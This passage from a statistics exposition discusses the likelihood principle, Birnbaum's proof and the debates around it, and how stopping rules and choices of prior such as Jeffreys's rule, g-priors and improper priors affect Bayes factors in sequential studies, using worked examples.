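Bayesians follow the principle almost automatically, because a constant like 4.25 cancels when they calculate the posterior. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) says the principle follows naturally from conditioning on the observed data, though it is not a theorem. For everyone else, accepting it is a drastic step, because p-values, error rates and confidence levels all violate it and they would have to give these up as measures of evidence. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, said he came to take the Bayesian approach seriously "only through recognition of the likelihood principle". Berger and Wolpert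 add that the principle left many other Bayesians little choice but to adopt the approach.

### Birnbaum's proof

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum gave frequentists a surprising reason to accept the likelihood principle. He argued that it follows from two milder principles that many of them already believed.

One is the *sufficiency principle*, under which outcomes with the same value of a sufficient statistic carry the same evidence. A statistic, or summary of the data, is *sufficient* if, once we know it, the remaining details have the same probabilities whatever θ is. In a trial of exactly 17 pairs, the total is sufficient because all 2,380 orders that give 13 to 4 are equally probable for any θ.

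Under the *conditionality principle*, the evidence depends only on the experiment that was performed, not on others that might have been. Berger and Wolpert imagine a chemist who tosses a coin to decide whether to send a substance for analysis to a laboratory in New York or to an equally good one in California. If the substance goes to California, the evidence is the same as if New York had never been an option.

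Birnbaum combined the two principles by mixing two experiments. Suppose the vitamin C investigator tosses a fair coin to choose between two plans. If it lands heads, the trial will have exactly 17 pairs. If it lands tails, the trial will continue until each treatment has done better in at least 4 pairs. Either plan can end with a score of 13 to 4.

1. By conditionality, "heads, then 13 to 4" carries the same evidence as 13 to 4 in a trial that always had 17 pairs.
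2. For the same reason, "tails, then 13 to 4" carries the same evidence as 13 to 4 in a trial that always used the other plan.
3. In the combined experiment, these two outcomes have probabilities of ½ × 2,380 θ¹³(1 − θ)⁴ and ½ × 560 θ¹³(1 − θ)⁴. If we learn only that one of them occurred, the chance that the coin landed heads is 2,380/2,940, or 81%, for every θ. A summary that merges the two and keeps all other outcomes separate is therefore sufficient, so the two carry the same evidence.
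4. It follows that 13 to 4 carries the same evidence under either plan.

The argument works for any two outcomes with proportional likelihoods, which gives the likelihood principle.

P-values have to break at least one of these steps. An analyst who takes the coin's result into account reports 0.049 after heads and 0.021 after tails, which breaks step 3. An analyst who analyzes the combined experiment as a whole, counting every result at least as lopsided under either plan, reports the average, 0.035, whichever way the coin lands. This satisfies step 3 but breaks steps 1 and 2.

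### Does the proof bind a frequentist?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that it doesn't in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2013), which *Statistical Science* published with several replies in 2014. She starts from a version of conditionality, going back to David Cox, that tells analysts to condition on the experiment they actually performed. An analyst who does this stops treating the result as an outcome of the combined experiment, so has no reason to apply sufficiency to it in step 3. Reporting 0.049 after heads and 0.021 after tails then violates neither principle.

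Philip Dawid replies in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014) that Mayo has changed the premise. Birnbaum's conditionality principle, he argues, is a claim that two outcomes carry equal evidence, not an instruction about which to analyse. Because equality works in both directions, the steps of the proof link up and the theorem stands. Michael Evans takes a middle view in another *Discussion* (2014), accepting Mayo's reasoning but doubting that it refutes the theorem. He also complains that people have used the theorem to argue against checking whether a model fits the data. Mayo answered her critics in a *Rejoinder* (2014). In 2015 the philosopher Greg Gandenberger published a new proof designed to avoid two common responses to Birnbaum's, but he too urged caution about using such proofs as arguments against frequentist methods.

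Dawid is right about the theorem, and Mayo is right that a frequentist can accept Cox's advice without accepting Birnbaum's premise. The proof therefore shows what a frequentist must reject, but no one has to accept the likelihood principle because of it.

In *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026) use the proof-checking program Lean to verify Birnbaum's theorem for models with finitely many outcomes and parameter values. Building on earlier work by Evans, they prove that conditionality implies the likelihood principle without sufficiency, because a chain of four conditionality steps can connect any two outcomes with proportional likelihoods. They also prove that a standard kind of p-value respects sufficiency but violates conditionality. In their example, one experiment produces a result with probability 0.1 under H0 and 0.2 under H1, and another produces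 a result with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4. Both results favour H1 by a factor of 2, but their p-values are 0.1 and 0.2.

Computer verification doesn't settle whether conditionality should be a claim of equality. Some statisticians have suggested that conditioning refines the evidence instead of preserving it. The argument would then fail, because some of its steps go from the experiment performed back to the mixture that might have produced it. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota leave this question open.

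Vos (2026), in *Strong Likelihood Principle*, objects to the conclusion rather than the proof. In Vos's account, a likelihood function assigns a number to each probability distribution in a family, and θ only labels the distributions. Two sampling plans produce two families, so their likelihood functions have different domains and cannot be proportional. Vos compares the likelihood principle to a law that equates fifty Canadian dollars with fifty US dollars because both currencies are called dollars.

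The families do differ. When the success probability is 0.5, 20 trials provide 25% more information about it, on average, than sampling until the eighth success, which takes only 16 trials on average. But this is an average over results that each plan might produce, and the two sides disagree about whether such averages matter once the results are in. The currency analogy also fits the vitamin C trial badly, because θ there is the chance that vitamin C does better in a pair, which doesn't depend on when the investigator intends to stop. Vos acknowledges that supporters of the likelihood principle think a shared parameter settles the question, and suggests renaming it the parameter principle.

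### Barnard changes his mind

The British statistician George Barnard first suggested in 1947 that stopping rules were irrelevant, and he told Savage about it in 1952. Savage was shocked that a fellow statistician could propose "an idea so patently wrong". By the time they debated it in public, in a discussion published in 1962, Savage thought it was obviously right and Barnard had begun to doubt it. Mayo reproduces the exchange in a blog post, *George Barnard's birthday*.

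Barnard still thought the stopping rule irrelevant when a researcher is choosing among fully specified hypotheses. But he had come to think it mattered when a researcher has only one hypothesis and wants to know whether the data agree with it, a case where Bayes' theorem can't help because there is no alternative. His example was someone who sets out to prove extrasensory perception by continuing the experiment until the result is significant at the one in ten thousand level. Barnard would ignore the proportion of correct guesses and ask how long it took to reach that level. If it took a very long time, the evidence would be very weak.

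A Bayes factor leads to much the same conclusion without using the sampling plan. In the earlier test of a normal mean, with a standard normal prior under H1, a result at exactly that significance level has a BF10 of about 180 after 100 observations, but only 1.9 after a million. The sample size is part of the data, so the Bayes factor already reflects how long the experimenter had to persist. This works only because the test has an H1 with a prior, which Barnard's second situation lacks. His objection is a good reason for caution when testing a single hypothesis, but it doesn't apply to Bayes factors.

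Savage also recalled Barnard's original argument that the design of a sequential experiment is ultimately what the experimenter intended, which nobody else can know. Sprenger quotes this argument as the Bayesian position and cites Savage for it, but Savage said that he had never been comfortable with the argument and was not advancing it. The likelihood principle doesn't need the argument, since the principle would make the stopping rule irrelevant even if the experimenter had published the rule in advance.

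### Armitage's persistent experimenter

In the same discussion, Peter Armitage gave the best-known example against the Bayesian position. In it, an experimenter samples from a normal distribution with known variance and a true mean of zero, and keeps going until the sample mean is two standard errors from zero. The experimenter is certain to stop, because the sample mean will eventually be more than any fixed number of standard errors from zero.

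Now suppose a Bayesian analyses the data with a flat prior, which gives equal weight to every real number. The posterior is centred on the sample mean, with a standard deviation of one standard error. A 95% *credible interval*, a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability, therefore excludes zero whenever the sample mean is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The experimenter was certain to exclude the true value, but under the stopping rule principle the Bayesian cannot take the stopping rule into account. In a recent post, *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)*, Mayo calls this an unwelcome result for Bayesians who ignore stopping rules.

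Edwards, Lindman and Savage accepted in their 1963 paper that an experimenter who keeps collecting data is certain to reach ordinary statistical significance eventually, even if H0 is true. But they held that the data mean exactly what they would have meant if the sample size had been fixed in advance. They wrote that researchers didn't even need a plan and could stop "when tired, when interrupted by your telephone" or when they ran out of money.

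The main Bayesian defence is a mathematical result. In 1996 Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed when a Bayesian cannot reason to a *foregone conclusion*, meaning one that the experimenter is certain to reach whether or not it is true. Savage and others had given earlier versions. Suppose a hypothesis has prior probability π, and the experimenter stops when its posterior probability reaches q. To get there, the Bayes factor for the hypothesis has to reach the target odds, q/(1 − q), divided by the prior odds, so the 1/k limit on misleading evidence becomes

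$$P(\text{ever reach } q \mid \text{hypothesis false}) \le \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{1-q}{q}$$

If a false hypothesis starts with a prior probability of 50%, the chance that its posterior probability reaches 95% is at most 5.3%, however long the experimenter continues.

The result requires a prior that is *countably additive*, which means that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. A flat prior over the whole number line can't satisfy this, because each unit interval would need a probability of zero, but the probabilities of all the intervals would have to add up to 1.

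Armitage's example depends only partly on the flat prior. Suppose the Bayesian instead uses a standard normal prior for the mean, and the measurements have a variance of 1. The 95% interval now excludes zero when the sample mean is more than 1.96√(1 + 1/n) standard errors from zero. If the true mean is exactly zero, an experimenter who keeps sampling is still certain to get such an interval eventually. This doesn't violate the theorem, because a continuous prior gives the exact value zero no probability, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to that case.

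A Bayesian who considers "no effect" a real possibility should give H0 its own prior probability, as a Bayes factor test does. The limit above then applies, and Armitage's experimenter will probably never find strong evidence against H0. The defence therefore succeeds for Bayes factors with proper priors, but it is much weaker for researchers who compute credible intervals from a continuous prior and treat an interval that excludes zero as proof of an effect.

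### Mayo and the capacity to detect error

Mayo holds that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a *severe test*, one that would probably have exposed a flaw if there was one. A procedure that is guaranteed to reject H0 will do so even if H0 is true, so by this standard its rejections are not evidence against H0. Her objection also applies when rejection is not guaranteed. She and Michael Kruse wrote in 2001 that the most important lesson of Armitage's example was that ignoring stopping rules can lead to a high probability of error, which the interpretation of the data will not reflect.

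This is a convincing criticism of an ordinary p-value from someone who kept collecting data until the result was significant. It has less force against a Bayes factor, because Bayesians also distrust a report that says only that the experimenter eventually reached significance. If this was certain under both hypotheses, the Bayes factor for that report is 1. The two sides disagree only when we have the full data. Bayesians then say that the number of observations and the size of the effect contain everything relevant, while Mayo also wants to know the probability that the procedure would go wrong.

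Mayo rejects the charge that this makes evidence depend on private intentions. In her view, the evidence depends on what the researcher did, and trying repeatedly until something works is part of the method. Berger and Wolpert had suggested that a frequentist would have to consider whether the researcher might have continued after a disappointing result, and even the probability of winning a grant to do so. Mayo calls this crazy. If a researcher planned 100 observations and got a p-value of 0.02, the p-value is still 0.02 even if the researcher might have continued after a worse result. On her account, error probabilities accumulate only up to the point where the experiment stops.

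This fits the stagewise ranking, which keeps Berger and Berry's unused second stage from raising the p-value. But the p-value can still depend on hypothetical behaviour. An earlier look at the data affects the error rate only because the researcher would have stopped if the result had been significant. A protocol can put this on public record, but without one, someone has to guess what the researcher would have done.

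Mayo also argues that it makes no sense to support preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans in advance, while denying that optional stopping affects the evidence. But Bayesians have other reasons to support preregistration. It helps readers detect unreported results and outcomes chosen after seeing the data, both of which can distort a Bayes factor as easily as a p-value.

### Relevant to the design, irrelevant to the evidence?

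Several philosophers have proposed compromises. In 1999, Andrew Backe suggested that Bayesians should avoid unreliable stopping rules when they design experiments. Fletcher objects that this doesn't help readers interpret an experiment already run with such a rule.

Before an experiment, the stopping rule matters to everyone because it affects the cost, the number of patients and the chances of error. Sprenger argues that once the experiment is over, the rule has no bearing on what the data show.

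One of his arguments is that an experimenter can cheat by lying about the sampling plan. Suppose an experimenter fixes the number of trials at 46 and finds 29 successes. The one-sided p-value is 0.052, just too high to publish. Faking data would be risky, since other researchers may fail to replicate the result. It is safer to claim that the plan was to continue until the seventeenth failure, which makes the p-value 0.036. The data are genuine, and no one can prove that the experimenter lied about the plan. A Bayes factor would be the same under either plan.

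Public registration would stop this trick. Sprenger answers that no plan can cover every eventuality, such as equipment failures or running out of money. But frequentists can usually handle these cases by treating the sample size as fixed if the reason for stopping had nothing to do with the results. Bayes factors can also be manipulated, since an experimenter could choose the prior after seeing the data. However, readers can see the prior and replace it, while they can't check whether the experimenter reported the stopping rule truthfully. This supports Berger and Berry's complaint that the experimenter, not the reader, controls the subjective part of a p-value, but it doesn't show that a stopping rule would be irrelevant if readers knew it for certain.

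Sprenger's other argument comes from decision theory. The same data can lead to rejecting H0 under some stopping rules but not others. Given those data, an analyst who ignores the stopping rule always makes the same decision, while one who takes it into account sometimes accepts H0 and sometimes rejects it. Always accepting has the lower expected loss if H0 is true, and always rejecting does if H1 is true. So either fixed decision is better than the second analyst's policy for some values of θ. Sprenger concludes that a frequentist who prefers the second policy must be relying on prior beliefs about θ, which frequentists want to avoid.

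This calculation holds the data fixed and averages only over the stopping rules that could have produced them. Frequentists judge a procedure over all the data it might produce, so the argument relies on a way of evaluating procedures that they reject. Sprenger also concedes that a frequentist could defend the second policy as a cautious compromise between the two fixed decisions.

### How to measure confirmation

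Bayesians disagree more than Sprenger's argument suggests. They have proposed many ways to measure how much data confirm a hypothesis, and the philosopher Daniel Steel pointed out in 2003 that some of these measures depend on more than the prior and posterior probabilities. In *Bayesian confirmation theory and the likelihood principle* (2007), Steel divides the likelihood principle into two claims. He finds a compelling Bayesian argument for one, but no compelling one for or against the other.

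*Stopping Rule and Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (2024) compares six measures of confirmation. Noninformative stopping rules never affect three of them: the difference between the posterior and prior probabilities, the logarithm of their ratio, and the logarithm of the Bayes factor. They sometimes affect the other three. One of these, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed, is the probability that the hypothesis and the data are both true minus the product of their separate probabilities. For H1 in the vitamin C trial, with even prior odds, it equals 0.0093 if the plan was to test 17 pairs and 0.0022 if the plan was to wait for 4 preferences on each side.

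The two values differ because 13 to 4 can occur in fewer orders under the second plan, which makes it less probable under both hypotheses. If the investigator reports the results in order instead of just the total, the difference disappears. Since the order adds no information about θ here, the difference looks more like a defect in Carnap's measure than a discovery about stopping rules. Steel is right that Bayesianism alone doesn't make stopping rules irrelevant, but Bayes factors satisfy the stopping rule principle.

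That property still appeals to people who are not defending Bayesian statistics. One of the criteria in Chugg and colleagues' 2026 comparison of measures of evidence is that neither the reason for stopping nor the unused parts of a protocol should affect the evidence.

### Fletcher's case for reliability

Fletcher revives the frequentist objection using a quantity that anyone with a measure of evidence, including a Bayesian, can calculate. This quantity is an experiment's *confirmational reliability*, the probability that it will not confirm a hypothesis beyond a chosen degree when a particular alternative is true. Fletcher argues that at least one of two requirements is plausible. The first is that an experiment should have some minimum reliability before its results can confirm anything. The second is that experiments whose results provide equal confirmation should not differ too much in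 reliability.

In his example, a biologist catches fruit flies one at a time to find out whether the proportion with white eyes is 0.5 (H0) or 0.6 (H1). The biologist stops as soon as the data favour 0.6 at all, or after seven flies. If the true proportion is 0.5, this experiment has a 73% chance of ending with evidence for 0.6, compared with 50% for an experiment with only one fly. If the first fly has white eyes, both experiments end with the same data and, according to the stopping rule principle, provide the same evidence.

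The 73% is less alarming than it sounds because it counts any Bayes factor above 1 as confirmation. Each white-eyed fly multiplies BF10 by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and each red-eyed fly by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so an experiment that stops because the data favour 0.6 cannot end with a BF10 above 1.2. The other 27% of experiments have an average BF10 of about 0.53, a larger shift, and toward the true hypothesis. Readers who pay attention to the size of the Bayes factor will rarely be badly misled. If the threshold for confirmation were 10 instead of 1, the chance of misleading evidence could not exceed 10% under any stopping rule. For two simple hypotheses like these, Bayes factors therefore meet a version of Fletcher's first requirement, as long as "confirm" means more than "favour slightly".

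His second requirement is harder to answer because it compares experiments with the same result. A supporter of the likelihood principle can agree that the seven-fly plan is less reliable but must deny that this weakens the evidence from one white-eyed fly. Frequentists see that denial as the original mistake. Fletcher has no formula for how much reliability to demand. He doesn't expect to convert committed opponents, but he wants them to acknowledge that their view gives reliability no independent role in judging evidence.

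## Choosing priors that keep the updating valid

A Bayes factor is independent of the stopping rule only if the priors don't depend on it. Researchers can break this condition without noticing, because several standard priors change with the sample size or the sampling plan.

Investigators also have to choose the priors before seeing the data. Suppose the vitamin C investigator waits for the first pair and then picks a one-sided H1. If vitamin C did better, the prior is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and if the placebo did better, from 0 to 0.5. BF10 after that pair is 1.5 either way, so the investigator was certain to find evidence for H1. If the direction had been chosen in advance, BF10 would be either 1.5 or 0.5, which average 1 if H0 is true.

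This suggests a check that works for any simple H0. The analyst calculates the Bayes factor that would follow each possible next observation, then averages these values, weighting each by the probability of that observation under H0. If the average differs from the current Bayes factor, something other than the data is changing the Bayes factor.

### Four types of prior

De Heide and Grünwald sort priors into four types according to what goes wrong with them under optional stopping:

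| Type | Prior | Example | Under optional stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Special prior on a nuisance parameter that both hypotheses share | 1/σ for the standard deviation in a t test | Calibrated at every value of the parameter |
| I | Proper prior that is the same for every design | Cauchy distribution for the effect size in a t test | Calibrated on average over the prior |
| II | Proper prior that uses the sample size or covariates | g-prior in regression | Unclear which prior applies |
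| III | Prior that changes with the stopping rule, and may be improper | Jeffreys's rule for a proportion | Depends on the plan, or undefined |

*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, the published version of their paper, merges the last two rows because the prior depends on the design in both cases. One analysis can also mix types of prior, as the usual Bayesian t test does by combining a 1/σ prior on the standard deviation with a Cauchy prior on the effect size.

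### Priors that use the sample size or covariates

Suppose a researcher gives 20 pots of wheat different doses of fertiliser, from 0.1 to 2, and tests whether growth depends on the dose. H1 has a slope β, the extra growth per unit of fertiliser. The *g-prior* for β is a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of

$$g\,\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{\sum x_i^2}$$

where the x's are the doses, σ² is the variance of the noise and g is a scale factor with a prior of its own. Dividing by the average squared dose puts the slope on a sensible scale whatever the units, which is convenient when the design is fixed.

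With one pot at each dose, the variance is 0.70gσ², and it would be the same if the researcher completed a planned second set, making 40 pots. But if the researcher looks at the results after adding only three pots, at the three lowest doses, the formula gives 0.80gσ² for these 23 pots. After another 11 pots, it gives 0.88gσ². De Heide and Grünwald ask whether the decision to stop should be based on the prior for the 23 pots so far or the one for the planned 40.

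Recalculating the prior at every look breaks the chain rule, because the Bayes factor for the first 20 pots and the one for all 23 start from different priors. Always using the prior for the largest planned design avoids this unless the experiment goes beyond the planned 40 pots. De Heide and Grünwald find neither solution convincing. A researcher can do better by calculating the variance once, from the planned design, and keeping it fixed however many pots are eventually used. This gives an ordinary proper prior, so the chain rule holds, though the prior may still poorly describe what anyone expects the fertiliser to do.

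The default priors that Erdogan Gunel and James Dickey devised for two-by-two tables, such as men and women by political party, have a similar problem. The software offers four versions, depending on which totals the researcher fixed in advance, and none was designed for someone who samples until the answer looks clear. Gunel and Dickey's own subjective reading of these priors gives the same posterior odds under every sampling scheme. But it requires the prior odds on H0 to change with the scheme as well, so a researcher can't start from even odds each time.

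### Jeffreys's rule and the vitamin C trial

For a parameter θ about which little is known, Jeffreys proposed a prior proportional to the square root of the *Fisher information*, which measures how much an experiment is expected to reveal about θ at each possible value of θ. Researchers who express θ differently, for example as a probability or as odds, then get equivalent priors.

For one pair in the vitamin C trial, the Fisher information is 1/[θ(1 − θ)]. Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, give the extension to sequential studies. The information in the whole experiment is the information in one observation times the expected number of observations, so the rule becomes

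$$\pi(\theta) \propto \sqrt{\frac{E_\theta(N)}{\theta(1-\theta)}}$$

where E_θ(N) is the expected number of pairs if the true value is θ. The stopping rule enters through this term.

If the plan is to test exactly 17 pairs, the expected number is 17 for every θ and makes no difference. The prior is then beta(1/2, 1/2), and the same calculation as before gives

$$BF_{10} = \frac{B(13.5,\,4.5)/B(0.5,\,0.5)}{(1/2)^{17}} = \frac{131{,}072}{56{,}162} \approx 2.33$$

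This is lower than the 3.06 from the uniform prior because beta(1/2, 1/2) gives more weight to values of θ near 0 and 1, which fit the data badly.

In Berger and Berry's two-stage plan, the investigator tests 17 pairs, then another 27 unless the first 17 split 13 to 4 or more unevenly. The expected number of pairs is 17 if θ is near 0 or 1, but 42.7 if θ is 1/2. Jeffreys's rule therefore puts more prior weight near 1/2. Numerical integration gives a BF10 of 2.50, so planning the second stage changed the Bayes factor even though the investigator never ran it.

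The third plan is to continue until the placebo has done better in 4 pairs. The expected number is now 4/(1 − θ), which grows without limit as θ approaches 1, and the prior is proportional to 1/[(1 − θ)√θ]. The area under this curve is infinite, so no constant can make it a probability distribution. With an arbitrary constant c in front, the 13 to 4 result gives

$$BF_{10} = c \times \frac{B(13.5,\,4)}{(1/2)^{17}} \approx 15.7\,c$$

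Setting c to 1 gives fairly strong evidence for vitamin C, and setting it to 0.01 gives odds of 6 to 1 against. Nothing in the rule or the data determines c, so the Bayes factor is undefined. It is also undefined under the plan to continue until each treatment has done better in at least 4 pairs.

Berger and Berry complained that a p-value depends on what the investigator intended to do. A Bayes factor also depends on those intentions when its prior is chosen by Jeffreys's rule. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) argues that objective priors in general, which are supposed to spare researchers a subjective choice, can leave the analysis dependent on someone's unknown intentions.

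The beta(1/2, 1/2) prior is harmless, but reapplying Jeffreys's rule for each sampling plan causes the problem. An investigator who adopts this prior at the start and keeps it under every plan gets 2.33 each time. This approach gives up some of the mathematical properties for which people value Jeffreys's rule. De Heide and Grünwald would instead use the fixed-sample version only in studies with a fixed sample size, which is safe but doesn't help someone who wants to stop early.

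### Improper priors on the tested parameter

The problem with c arises whenever a parameter appears in only one hypothesis and has an improper prior. Suppose the observations are normal with a variance of 1. Their mean is zero under H0, and the prior under H1 gives every possible mean the same weight c. The posterior for the mean is usable because c appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' theorem and cancels. In the Bayes factor, however, c multiplies the marginal likelihood under H1, and nothing under H0 cancels it.

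Statisticians have proposed several repairs that use some of the data to turn the improper prior into a proper one. James Berger and Luis Pericchi's *intrinsic Bayes factor* takes a training sample just large enough for this, computes the Bayes factor for the remaining data, and averages the result over all possible training samples. Anthony O'Hagan's *fractional Bayes factor* instead raises the whole likelihood to a small power b and uses that as the training information. In the normal example a single observation is enough for training. With b set to 1/n, the two methods give

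$$BF_{10}^{\text{intrinsic}} = \frac{e^{z^2/2}}{\sqrt{n}} \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-x_i^2/2}, \qquad BF_{10}^{\text{fractional}} = \frac{e^{(1-1/n)\,z^2/2}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where z is again the sample mean divided by its standard error. The constant c has gone from both.

Unfortunately, the chain rule no longer holds. After one observation, both formulas give exactly 1. If H0 is true, the expected value after the second observation should therefore also be 1, whatever the first observation was. But by either method, the expected value is about 1.6 if the first observation was 2, and about 0.8 if it was 0. No conditional Bayes factor could produce these changes. The chain rule fails because each new observation changes how the formula treats the old ones, either by adding a training sample to the average or by reducing b.

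The expected value after two observations is still 1 when averaged over all possible first observations. A researcher who always takes two observations is therefore not misled on average, but one who takes a second only when the first is large is misled on average.

One version of the repair preserves the chain rule by setting aside a fixed initial sample, such as the first observation, and never counting it as evidence. Hendriksen and colleagues prove that once the initial sample has made the posteriors proper, later updates multiply correctly, and calibration holds for any stopping rule applied after that. But the result depends on which observation came first. With ten observations and a z of 2, BF10 is 2.34 if the first observation was 0 and 0.32 if it was 2. A proper prior for the tested parameter is usually easier to defend.

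### The exception for unknown scales

Improper priors can work for nuisance parameters. In a t test the standard deviation σ is unknown under both hypotheses, and the usual prior for it is 1/σ, which has an infinite total. Any constant in front of it appears in both marginal likelihoods and cancels. If H1 also gives the effect size, μ/σ, a standard normal prior, the result is

$$BF_{10} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}\left(1 - \frac{\left(\sum x_i\right)^2}{(n+1)\sum x_i^2}\right)^{-n/2}$$

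Multiplying every observation by 100, as when converting metres to centimetres, doesn't change the Bayes factor. If σ doubles while the effect size stays the same, every observation doubles, so the Bayes factor has the same distribution for every σ.

Hendriksen and colleagues prove that this gives much stronger guarantees than an ordinary prior does. The Bayes factor is calibrated at each value of σ, not just on average over a prior for σ. If H0 is true, the chance that the Bayes factor ever reaches k is also at most 1/k whatever σ is, even though H0 is composite. The proof covers other symmetries, such as adding a constant to every observation, as long as both hypotheses share the symmetry and the nuisance parameter has the matching prior, known as the *right Haar prior*. Some analysts have used 1/σ² instead of the right Haar prior, and *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*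 notes that the guarantee then fails.

The stronger guarantees also require the stopping rule to depend only on quantities that stay the same when the units change. A researcher can stop when BF10 reaches 20, or use any rule based on the ratios between observations. Stopping when the sum of squares reaches 20 breaks this requirement, because the study would end sooner if the researcher recorded heights in centimetres rather than metres.

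An example with two observations shows how such a rule can do harm. Suppose H0 is true and σ is 1. The Bayes factor is always 1 after the first observation. Its expected value after the second is about 1.04 if the first observation was 1 and 0.87 if it was 0, and these expectations average 1 over all first observations. A rule that uses the absolute size of the first observation can pick out the cases where the expectation is above 1, but this is impossible for a rule that uses only ratios. The effect here is tiny, and Hendriksen and colleagues say that violations are hard to demonstrate by simulation. The sum-of-squares rule does not change the value of the Bayes factor, because it uses only the observed data, but it does remove the guarantee at each separate σ.

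Some nuisance parameters lack the necessary symmetry. For example, in a test of whether men and women are equally likely to support a party, the probability they share under the null hypothesis is a nuisance parameter. It must stay between 0 and 1, so it can't be freely shifted or rescaled. De Heide and Grünwald know of no prior that would give the same protection in this case.

Another option is to give σ no prior. Ritmeester (2026), in *No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals*, proposes computing the posterior from a summary of the data whose distribution depends only on the parameter of interest. For example, the distribution of the t statistic depends on the effect size but not on σ separately. The resulting conclusion is right for someone who has seen only the summary, but a reader who knows something about σ and inspects the raw data might reach a different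 one.

### Calibration when the effect is fixed

The Cauchy prior on the effect size is proper and doesn't change with the design, so it satisfies every condition so far. But De Heide and Grünwald use simulations like Rouder's to argue that researchers should be careful about stopping early with this prior.

In their example, wheat grows to an average of 1 metre with an old fertiliser, and they test whether a new one changes that average. They simulated 20,000 experiments under each hypothesis, first with 10 observations each, and then with sampling continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 or the sample reached 25. When they drew the effect size in each H1 experiment from the Cauchy prior, the Bayes factors were calibrated under both sampling plans.

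They then fixed the mean under H1 at 1.3 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. With 10 observations, the observed odds differed somewhat from the stated odds but still rose roughly in line with them. With optional stopping the mismatch was much larger, and in experiments that stopped early the stated odds were much higher than the observed odds. Other fixed effects gave similar results. In a simulated survey of 100 men and 100 women, using one of the Gunel and Dickey priors, optional stopping removed even the rough relationship between stated and observed odds.

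The eight-pair vitamin C trial shows why. It stops with a BF10 of 3.2 if the first four pairs agree in either direction, which happens 12.5% of the time under H0. How often it happens when vitamin C has an effect depends on the size of the effect:

| True θ | Chance that the first four pairs agree | Ratio to the chance under H0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15.5% | 1.24 |
| 0.7 | 24.8% | 1.99 |
| 0.8 | 41.1% | 3.29 |
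| 0.9 | 65.6% | 5.25 |

The reported 3.2 is the average of such ratios over the uniform prior. If all remedies that work had a θ of 0.6, four agreeing pairs would be hardly more common among them than among remedies that don't work. When a study stops very early, its data usually suggest a large effect. If true effects are small, the apparent effect is mostly luck, and similar data are nearly as common under H0.

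This mismatch can also occur with a fixed sample size. In a trial that always tests eight pairs, a unanimous result has a BF10 of 28.4, but it is only 2.2 times as common when θ is 0.6 as when θ is 0.5. De Heide and Grünwald's simulations show that stopping early can make the dependence on the prior worse, but not that a fixed sample size removes it.

### The subjective Bayesian's reply

A subjective Bayesian, for whom a prior is a statement of personal belief, can object that the fixed-effect test is the wrong test, because nobody running the trial knows that θ is 0.6. Anyone who did would make that value the alternative hypothesis. Someone who is uncertain should average over the possible values, and calibration then holds under any noninformative stopping rule. Rouder (2014) cites Dennis Lindley, who wrote in 1957 that a test based on Bayes' theorem does not depend on the stopping rule,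 "at least amongst a wide class of such rules".

De Heide and Grünwald accept this for people who believe their priors, and they test belief by willingness to bet. Under the beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, θ is about ten times as likely to be within 0.01 of 0 or 1 as to be between 0.49 and 0.51. Someone who believed this about vitamin C should accept a bet that pays 11 cents if one treatment does better in at least 99% of pairs and costs a dollar if the two are almost exactly equal. De Heide and Grünwald offered a similar bet about a coin to several Bayesians who were willing to use the prior, and most refused.

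The standard Cauchy prior is little better. If corn usually grows to 2 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, this prior implies a probability of just over 1 in 20 that a new fertiliser will add at least 6 metres to the average height. Under a standard normal prior, the probability is about one in a billion.

The subjective reply is logically sound, but few published Bayes factors meet its condition, because most researchers choose their priors at least partly for convenience. For them, calibration on average over the prior is guaranteed only for a population of effects that they don't think exists. Even the founders of subjective Bayesianism advised against relying on a single exact prior. Savage wrote of "an aura of vagueness" around many judgements of personal probability, and Bruno de Finetti wanted to know what happens when the initial opinion changes within a reasonable neighbourhood.

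### Checking a proposed prior

Before collecting data, a researcher can check a prior in five steps:

1. Write it down with numbers in it. If the formula contains the sample size, the covariates, an estimate from the data or the stopping rule, replace that quantity with a fixed value.
2. Make sure that the prior for any parameter found in only one hypothesis has a total probability of 1.
3. Use an improper prior only for a nuisance parameter that both hypotheses share, in the form that matches its symmetry, and choose a stopping rule that doesn't depend on the units.
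4. If H0 is simple, confirm at a few points that the expected next Bayes factor under H0 equals the current one.
5. Draw some effects from the prior and ask whether they look like effects in the field. If a twentieth of them are absurd, narrow the prior.

These steps still leave room for several reasonable priors, so the researcher should also report a sensitivity analysis. For the vitamin C data, four priors that pass the first four steps give:

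| Prior for θ under H1 | BF10 for 13 to 4 |
|---|---|
| beta(1/2, 1/2) | 2.33 |
| beta(5, 5), concentrated around 1/2 | 2.94 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 3.06 |
| Uniform from 0.5 to 1 | 6.0 |

All four favour H1, but none strongly, and the largest difference comes from ruling out harm. The choice of prior sometimes matters less. In *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025), replacing a uniform prior with beta(1/2, 1/2) gave similar results.

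In a sequential study, the prior also affects when the researcher stops. An investigator with a Bayes factor threshold of 3 would have stopped at 13 to 4 under the uniform prior but continued under beta(1/2, 1/2). A reader who prefers beta(1/2, 1/2) can still use its Bayes factor of 2.33 without correcting for when the investigator stopped, because the decision to stop depended only on data that the reader also has.

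## Setting thresholds and planning a sequential Bayes factor study

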